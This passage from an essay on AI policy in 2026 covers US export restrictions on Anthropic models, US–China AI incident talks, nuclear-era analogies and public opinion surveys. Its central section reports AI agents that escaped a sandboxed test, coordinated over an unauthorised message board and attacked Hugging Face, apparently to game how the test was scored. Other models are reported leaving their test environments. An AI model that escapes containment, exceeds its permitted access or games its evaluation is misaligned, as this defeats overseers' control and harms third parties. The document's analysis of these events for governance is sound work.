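Even for the bomb, the government ultimately failed to enforce the rule against a magazine. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced it together from interviews, plant tours and published sources. In March Judge Robert Warren barred publication. He reasoned that wrongly barring the article would infringe free speech, but wrongly allowing it could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison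 printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case in September and the article appeared. No higher court ever decided whether the state can make a private person's own work secret.

Like the magazine, Anthropic argued that the government was suppressing something already available elsewhere. The magazine at least had a hearing before the judge issued his injunction, whereas Anthropic had to obey a letter it received on a Friday afternoon. The government had a practical advantage in 2026 that it lacked in 1979. A secret can't be recalled once a newspaper has printed it, but Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the weights had never left its control.

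### A security claim that needed no vote

In securitisation theory's terms, Lutnick was the main securitising actor and the United States was the referent object, which he presented as vulnerable to foreign military intelligence. The executive order similarly aims to protect government networks and critical infrastructure and to strengthen American "global AI dominance". It mentions neither human extinction nor loss of control. Judge Warren, by contrast, had justified his injunction on behalf of everyone. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), a bill about systems that act on their own came only in July, when two congressmen proposed an AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

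The Commerce Department set aside some of its normal procedure. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the steps that the 2018 law requires before the government controls an emerging technology, including public notice and consultation between agencies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that no other agencies had reviewed the order and said that none had to. The June order went further than the 2022 chip controls because the government claimed a power that it had previously advised it did not have. The order is therefore closer to an extraordinary measure than any of the chip rules, although a court might still have found it lawful.

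Few people outside the administration accepted the claim. Anthropic complied under threat of criminal penalties and called the order a misunderstanding. Several critics still agreed that the danger was real. Warner wanted mandatory testing before release, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. They wanted a law with standards that apply to every company.

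The administration did not need to persuade them first. In the Copenhagen School's account, an audience grants emergency powers, but a broadly worded statute lets an official take them and justify their use later. The threat of restrictions also outlasted the order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the path in the executive order, which puts considerable pressure on them to accept the voluntary reviews.

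### Allies, foreign staff and the value of a few months

Paganini (2026) complains in *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* that America's closest intelligence partners, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lost access to the models without warning. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, reportedly lost access too. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes European officials' frustration at depending on decisions made in Washington. The Atomic Energy Act had similarly shut Britain out in 1946.

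The order also barred foreign researchers at Anthropic from the models they worked on. Rozenshtein warns that these researchers could include the people needed to repair the safeguards, and that American companies would struggle to recruit abroad if such controls became common. Lutnick seems to have recognised the problem, since his letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5.

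The restriction on Fable 5 probably did nothing to keep the Amazon finding from China, because a Chinese model could already reproduce that finding. The case for restricting Mythos 5 is stronger, since Anthropic says that no other model is as good at finding and exploiting flaws. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. With the same lag, one would match Mythos 5 in about January 2027, even if Washington had never lifted the ban. Blocking access might lengthen the lag by making distillation harder, though nobody has measured by how much.

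A lead of a few months helps defenders most, because they can find and repair flaws in hospitals, banks and power grids before attackers have an equally good model. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. If a ban meant to protect this lead also applies to defenders, they lose time for repairs every week it lasts.

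## The US–China incident channel and AI talks of 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from accessing two AI models, citing the danger of foreign military intelligence. By September it was negotiating with China about AI accidents that could harm both countries. The two governments had held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under President Biden. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 with making the two countries' discussion of AI more pragmatic.

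### From Washington to Shenzhen

Xi Jinping, China's leader, visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own account of their agreement to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the channel is for "SI incidents". It adds that both leaders agreed to use that term. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), refers only to AI. Asked about the difference, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Beijing respected the American choice of words, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*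 (2026). The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

The choice of term affects which incidents the channel would cover. If "superintelligence" is taken literally, there are no incidents to report yet, but in Washington's looser sense of the word, even a chatbot malfunction might count. Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

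Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, negotiated the channel and is the best source on its purpose. Before the September summit he named two of the risks under discussion, AI agents that behave uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). An OpenAI agent had already gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Washington had not given loss of control as a reason for its chip rules or its June order, both aimed at China, but it discussed a version of that danger with China in these talks.

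In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

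Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. These are two different standards. Some warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a sailor's approval. A rule about any military decision would seem to forbid that, but a rule about major actions probably would not. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a person's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike.

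No written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi urged both countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but Centrum.cz notes that he named no restrictions on military systems. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought guardrails were good, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

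Biden and Xi had pledged more narrowly in November 2024 that people would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen version would cover far more, but the White House did put the earlier one in writing. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding works. Checking compliance would be hard because, from outside, a missile strike looks the same whether an officer or a program chose the target. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is also technically "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine.

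Neither government has published anything from the two summits that limits how powerful an AI system a country may build or lets one country inspect the other's work.

### The hotline of 1963 and the accidents agreement of 1971

Berkowitz mentions that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was actually a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach President Kennedy through the American embassy in Moscow. Khrushchev later saved time by having Radio Moscow broadcast his reply. The Soviet ambassador in Washington recalled giving his coded telegrams to a bicycle messenger and hoping he would not stop on the way.

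Strategists had suggested a direct link before the crisis, but both leaders did not see how dangerous the delays were until it happened. Their negotiators signed an agreement in June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It carried text so that each side could translate carefully and think before answering.

The hotline was useful even though it did not limit weapons or give anyone the right to inspect them. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were going to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an American intervention. The AI channel could prevent similar misunderstandings. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think the US government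 was attacking, and a quick message could correct that.

The accidents agreement came nine years after the Cuban crisis and had other causes as well. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium in both places. The superpowers had also begun talks on limiting strategic arms, and their negotiators worked out the agreement alongside them. Under its terms, which both governments accepted on 30 September 1971, each country must:

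- maintain and improve its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons;
- tell the other at once about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war;
- try to make the weapon harmless if the weapon is its own;
- tell the other at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or interference, where this could create a risk of nuclear war;
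- give notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory towards the other country.

Bessent's alert system is closer to this agreement than to the hotline, but it lacks the agreement's list of duties. The negotiators of 1971 could define an incident by a possible nuclear explosion, which both sides feared and would recognise. Negotiators on AI would have to decide whether to count an agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's computers, an agent that copies itself to a server its owner does not control, or a training run that produces an unexpected skill. An early report of an unexpected skill might do the most to prevent a collapse, but governments will be least willing to send it because it would also reveal the project's progress to a rival.

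Another difficulty is that private companies run most advanced AI systems. The American and Soviet armed forces held the nuclear weapons, so each government could expect to hear of an accident from its own officers, but a government cannot pass on what a company has not told it. A working channel would therefore need domestic laws requiring developers to report incidents quickly. The duty to make the weapon harmless would also be harder to carry out with an escaped AI model, which, unlike a lost bomb, can be in several places at once.

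A channel also works only if someone answers it. Washington and Beijing have had a line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Six months earlier, Beijing had cancelled several rounds of military talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Chinese officials have refused to talk as a way of showing displeasure, and an AI incident serious enough for an alert might well happen during such a dispute. The September summit gives some hope, because the two armed forces agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

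### Sharing safety without sharing secrets

Comparing test methods, as Bessent proposes, would go further than exchanging alerts. The nearest nuclear equivalent is sharing safety technology, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). A country may gain by giving a rival this technology because it has an interest in the rival's weapons being safe from accidents and theft. Ding compares what the United States did for the Soviet Union, Russia and China, among others, and finds that the result depended heavily on how complex the technology was.

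The simple case is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s and wanted the Soviet Union to have them too. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech. Soviet engineers could develop their own locks from the speech, which revealed nothing about the design of American bombs.

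Later safety devices were built more deeply into the weapon, so an engineer who explained how to fit one would have to discuss the weapon itself. Engineers also learn much of the necessary skill by working side by side and seldom write it down. Ding argues that sharing this knowledge exposes secrets and therefore needs trust. In the 1990s American and Russian weapons scientists built that trust through years of visits and joint projects. Contacts between American and Chinese laboratories began in the same decade but were much more limited, and they broke down amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs.

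Russia was an easy partner in those years because it was short of money and no longer treated the United States as its main enemy. Politics may therefore explain part of what Ding attributes to trust between scientists. The Chinese case is more like the present one and less encouraging.

If Ding is right, Washington and Beijing could soon exchange simpler things, such as a format for incident reports, a list of dangerous abilities to test for, or the principle that a person must approve certain actions. Details of the safeguards would be harder to share. A full description of the classifier that Anthropic trained for Fable 5 would help Chinese engineers build their own, but would also show an attacker how to get past it. Sharing AI safeguards also raises a problem that coded locks did not, because a lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful, while a method that makes a model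 follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and perhaps a better weapon.

### Why Beijing wants control but no slowdown

Chinese officials speak of extreme risks from AI. At the Security Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned against letting the technology become a runaway horse. Yi Zeng, who had signed the extinction statement that May, told the same meeting that AI carries a risk of human extinction. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, whose list of possible future risks includes systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. These passages describe the threat of collapse about as plainly as any official American text does.

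Xi himself uses milder language. In Washington in September he called for AI development to remain "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). His foreign minister, Wang Yi, summed up the agreement as a joint effort to prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI", in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). A government can oppose misuse, which is the user's fault, without slowing AI development. Human control is more demanding, at least for researchers who think nobody yet knows how to keep control of a superintelligence. Chinese officials say good management can achieve it while development continues.

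Beijing has reasons to resist a slowdown even if it takes the danger seriously. A halt for all countries, like the one in the draft treaty, would leave China behind, and the government relies on AI for economic growth. The loudest calls for restraint in 2026 also came from the heads of American companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in September that pacing AI would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

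Amodei's own words gave them some grounds for suspicion, but a warning can serve the interests of the person giving it and still be true. Trump made almost the reverse accusation, calling fears that AI threatens human existence a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Both governments treated a warning about collapse as a move in their rivalry. They may have had different slowdowns in mind, since the same one could not favour each side over the other. Trump objects to rules that would hold back American companies, while China would lose from a common halt that preserved the American lead.

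Trump and Xi are closer to each other than to the people who want a treaty. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi's remarks about control were more cautious, but he did not ask for a limit on development either. By November, Trump's tone had softened a little, and he told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on "reasonable" rules (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

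### Chips on Monday, talks on Thursday

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad, tightening a control meant to hold China back. That same week, the US government claimed to have reached an understanding with China about keeping people in charge of AI.

Bessent sees no conflict between the two policies. He told CNBC that the United States must stay ahead and that its laboratories' lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He said the understanding about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He is right that the policies are compatible, because the understanding asks neither side to give up anything in the race to build better models. A country can compete and still require an officer to approve an attack. Inspections of data centres or a limit on training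 would have been much harder to announce in the same week as the chip rule.

Both governments' military plans put some strain on even this modest understanding. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Liao told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. Commanders who want faster decisions will be tempted to give people less time to think.

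Optimists can point out that Washington and Beijing can share a danger without trusting each other. Neither wants its own agents to start a war or a criminal group to take down its hospitals. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) cites analysts who saw no major breakthrough in September but valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. There is some support for this view in the events of 1963, when the superpowers signed the test ban treaty less than seven weeks after agreeing on the hotline. However, both agreements followed a crisis that had frightened both leaders, so the hotline may have done little to bring about the treaty. The AI incidents of 2026 have embarrassed companies and worried officials, but they have not brought two presidents close to war.

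The published record supports the sceptics. On 19 November, nearly two months after the first summit, officials still had to settle the details of the channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which seems to rule out the natural next step. The channel would also carry a warning only after somebody had noticed a problem. If a developer lost control of a superintelligence, the message might arrive too late for the other government to act. The channel therefore offers reasonable protection against accidental war but only weak protection against collapse.

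Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade will take some of their attention, because the US–China tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree on common AI standards when they meet in Manchester in November 2027. He will probably begin with private talks because any agreement would need approval from both Washington and Beijing, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

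## How far the warnings of 2026 moved governments

The talks between the United States and China followed a summer in which AI agents attacked a company and the heads of leading laboratories called for slower development. The people warning about AI had authority and could point to a recent incident, so the months from July to November 2026 are a fair test of whether governments accept the claim that AI threatens human survival and are willing to act on it.

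### From Hugging Face to Shenzhen

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets for other developers. OpenAI found a week later that the agents were probably its own. It had been testing their hacking skills in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the main aim of the attack was to learn how the test was scored.

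Safety researchers had long predicted that an AI system might pursue a goal its makers did not intend and get past the barriers around it. These agents did both, but the goal was trivial and the attack killed nobody, so people could cite the incident either as a preview of catastrophe or as an ordinary security failure.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Employees of AI companies also issued a letter of warning, and on 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the extinction statement, warned Congress in a briefing.

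President Trump had rejected the warnings by 14 September. Hill's *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’* (2026) reports that he refused new guardrails as technology leaders called for a slower pace. Axios quoted him saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A week later, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), he mocked people who had predicted that everyone would soon be dead and said robots would not attack humans any time soon.

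On 29 September, however, he signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's technology chief. Trump told it to coordinate the federal government so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). This aim treats the nation as what needs protecting and falling behind as the danger.

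The force's name reflects an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, notes that the order binds only those agencies, although Trump called anyone who uses the older term "the enemy". The change makes the warnings harder to express, because in official American usage a call to ban superintelligence now sounds like a call to ban all AI.

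Trump sounded more cautious at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said "We have to be careful" and described the technology as "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". In the same speech, he promised to block "anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* also reports both his call for caution and his opposition to restrictions.

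### Requests and results

| What people asked for | What the US government had done by 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Signed a voluntary accord that includes external auditors |
| A slower pace across the industry | Refused |
| Cooperation with other countries | Agreed with China on a dialogue and an incident channel, without limits on development |
| A law that lets the government block dangerous models | Passed no such law |

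The accord came closest to meeting a request, but it mostly confirmed what companies had already offered. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators more than two weeks before the signing. The government added four more companies and the president's endorsement. Breaking the promise would embarrass a company but would not be illegal.

In the terms of securitisation theory, Trump rejected the threat in September and accepted a small part of it in November, but he never agreed to an extraordinary measure to protect humanity. The most forceful American action of the year, the June order against two of Anthropic's models, came before the Hugging Face attack and cited foreign military intelligence.

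Voters were more receptive, though many had other worries. In the midterm elections at the start of November, Democrats in Nevada, Texas and Ohio won after promising closer regulation of AI and opposing new data centres. The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* reports that the party plans a series of AI bills when it takes control of Congress in January. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects "a tsunami of new rules and oversight". The campaigns drew on anger about data centres and fear for jobs, and other local complaints were about electricity and water. People can have all these concerns without believing that AI could end human life. New laws might still reduce that danger, for example by requiring tests before release, but they would have come through ordinary politics.

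### Why great powers seldom act for humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, had tried to explain this kind of result before it happened. In his University of Toronto dissertation, he asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against threats to all of humanity. He died in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, so he could not have fitted his account of AI to later events. The dissertation's abstract appears in *Nathan A Sears 1987–2023*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

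Sears studied the attempt to place atomic energy under international control from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. No world authority can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Within each of them, people who warn of a danger to humanity compete with people who warn of a danger to the nation. The powers may be able to agree on joint action if the first group prevails, but if the second does, each puts its own strength first. In Sears's words, macrosecuritisation fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

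He expected three conditions to influence which side wins. The first is how stable the distribution of power is, since a state that fears being overtaken has more reason to worry about its rival. The second is the power and interests of the people at home who try to persuade the government, and the third is what political leaders believe about threats.

The distribution of power was unstable in 2026, as one would expect from Sears's explanation. Chinese models trailed American ones by only months, and many Americans thought China was already ahead. Trump's beliefs also fit that explanation, because he described a warning about human survival as a plot to help China.

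Some of the richest and best-connected companies in the United States argued for restraint and lost. The idea that the country was in a race with China also had influential advocates, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the actors who built and promoted it were "almost entirely" US-associated. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington research institute, told Transformer how it affected politicians: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done" (*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). The same companies had often used that argument. In 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators that he wanted sensible regulation "that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which blames the language of an arms race for weakening domestic AI rules. Officials had heard the companies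 describe a race for years, so they had some reason to doubt those companies' requests to slow down.

Sears's theory also leaves out the attraction of money. It sets fear of a rival against fear of extinction, but Trump often spoke about AI without mentioning either. Two days after the midterms he told the states that AI data centres were "GOLD" and would make them "RICH". A leader who sees a technology mainly as a source of wealth may ignore a warning even if he has no rival in mind.

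Sears also counted the United States, China and Russia as the three states that could each destroy humanity on their own, taking nuclear war, climate change and AI together. On the day of his Shenzhen speech, Trump said he would meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin that afternoon or evening to "discuss more opportunities for all three".

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that rival states can sometimes reach an agreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all signed it in 1972, during the Cold War. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that his government did so partly in the national interest, because its own research could help adversaries acquire such weapons. They think a state might similarly start by protecting itself from dangerous AI and seek an international agreement later. But the convention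 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing.

### A danger without a Hiroshima

*The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, published in Foreign Affairs in September 2026, instead attributes the weak response to the lack of an event like the bombing of Hiroshima to turn fear of AI into political action. In the versions carried by Minval and Dnes.bg, the article acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported models that left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. Those reports alarmed Washington, but they were unlikely to sustain the pressure needed for a lasting system of oversight, because the events were far from most people's lives and had caused no large-scale harm.

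The idea that people respond more to what they can see than to what they read about explains the midterm campaigns quite well. Voters could see data centres being built nearby, but they only read about the Hugging Face attack. The idea is less convincing as an explanation of why governments cooperate. The great powers discussed international control because of Hiroshima, but the talks failed. Stalin also saw how much he needed a bomb of his own, and within two weeks of the destruction of Nagasaki he had set up a special committee to build one. An AI disaster could likewise lead rival governments both to discuss controls and to speed up their own AI programmes, if they saw from it how powerful the technology had become.

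The hotline and the test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, which killed very few people. No biological attack before the Biological Weapons Convention had affected world politics as Hiroshima did, although Japan had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War. Evidently, a private scare among leaders or a calculation of national interest can partly substitute for a public catastrophe in moving governments to act.

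The Foreign Affairs article also warns against admiring the nuclear record too much. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up largely because of the cost. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane also strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. The world's 81 years without nuclear war therefore owe something to luck. The article concludes that the world cannot wait for an AI disaster before acting. That seems right, because a disaster bad enough to persuade people to act might not be survivable.

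### What survey respondents fear

Many critics, including Afina and Lewis, complain that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran the first in the United States in February 2024 with 3,000 people, the second that May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

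Each experiment randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated various harms and benefits, including by how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years and how much they would matter.

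Reading about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

The warnings did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The strongest evidence of a reduction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the difference just missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, small enough to be chance. Participants in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones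 and thought AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms.

These results are good evidence against the claim that headlines about extinction make readers stop caring about present harms. They are weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and might spend a session debating extinction while a law on bias waits. Participants also saw the headlines only once, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. The results are discouraging for people who want governments to treat AI as an emergency, because participants who read the extinction headlines still rated those dangers as less likely than ordinary ones.

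Surveys on rivalry suggest that Americans want to lead in AI, but not regardless of the consequences. In June 2026, 43 per cent told the Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, while 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important. Republicans valued leadership more than Democrats did, by 54 per cent to 34. Three times as many respondents named China as the more advanced country as named the United States, although many said they were not sure.

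RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* gives a more hawkish impression. RAND asked people to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10 and found that their views broadly matched the White House's talk of a race. The result is hard to compare with Pew's because the scales differ. As reported, neither question covered what people would give up for American leadership.

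When pollsters state the trade-off, more respondents choose safety. In a forced-choice poll by Change Research in April 2026, a majority of registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Jones (2026) reports a similar pattern in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants stronger copyright protection, commissioned that poll, so it had an interest in the result. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* concluded from an earlier survey experiment that communicating the dangers of an arms race requires explaining the trade-offs between policies.

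*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between packages of rules whose features varied at random, to show how much each feature mattered to them. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, while political ideology made no clear difference. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authority to company authority.

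The experiment varied the rules but not the reasons for them, so it cannot show whether a warning about extinction persuades people better than a warning about China. The American polls cannot show this either, because they did not randomly assign different warnings. They do show that public opinion did not force the Trump administration to refuse to regulate. Strong support for regulation in both the United States and China also suggests that governments are the main obstacle to a common approach, although people in China may be less free to tell a pollster what they think.

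### Emergency or ordinary risk management

Many critics object to describing AI as a threat to human survival. According to an essay in Undark, there is no obvious path from models that predict the next word to a machine that could form hostile intentions or escape every attempt to contain it. The people warning about AI are often the ones selling it, and one explanation offered in the essay is that a company gives up less by discussing a hypothetical danger than by fixing the harms its products already cause.

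The events of 2026 weaken parts of both objections. OpenAI's agents got past their containment without hostile intent, so a system may not need such intent to be dangerous. Amodei asked for outsiders in his own laboratory and for a slower pace, both of which could cost Anthropic money. Suspicion is still reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and audits more easily than small competitors can, and requiring them of everyone would protect the leaders' position.

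Some writers worry instead about what governments would do if they believed the warnings. Wæver distrusted securitisation partly for this reason, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention mass surveillance as an extreme possibility. CISAC warns that comparisons with nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race. In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (November 2026), Steven Cash asked why Trump seemed to believe that he alone should govern AI. Trump had dismissed the danger but still presented himself as the only safeguard the country needed, so a leader can claim special authority over AI without anyone first accepting that it threatens survival.

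Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather build on the risk-based approach they found in Biden's 2023 executive order. Governments would plan for decades instead of declaring an emergency, and would weigh safety against other social and economic goals. Rivals could take part without first naming each other as enemies. They admit that this approach can make insecurity seem permanent and normal, and that it depends on trust between countries that currently have little.

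Defenders of the survival framing answer that some unlikely dangers still justify precautions. *Big bang, low bar*, written in response to a Nature editorial against talk of an AI doomsday, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 per cent. If that estimate were right, a precaution that lowered the chance to 4 per cent would be worth up to a hundredth of everything at stake.

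But insurers and engineers reason this way every day, so the reasoning supports ordinary risk management as much as emergency politics. To justify an emergency, defenders must also argue that normal politics is too slow to prevent a harm nobody can reverse. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, but a society that lost control of a superintelligence might not get to learn from it. This argument has some force in the United States, where the new Congress cannot pass anything before January 2027 and Trump can veto what it does pass. The June order, by contrast, took effect within hours, though it also took a useful tool away from people repairing software.

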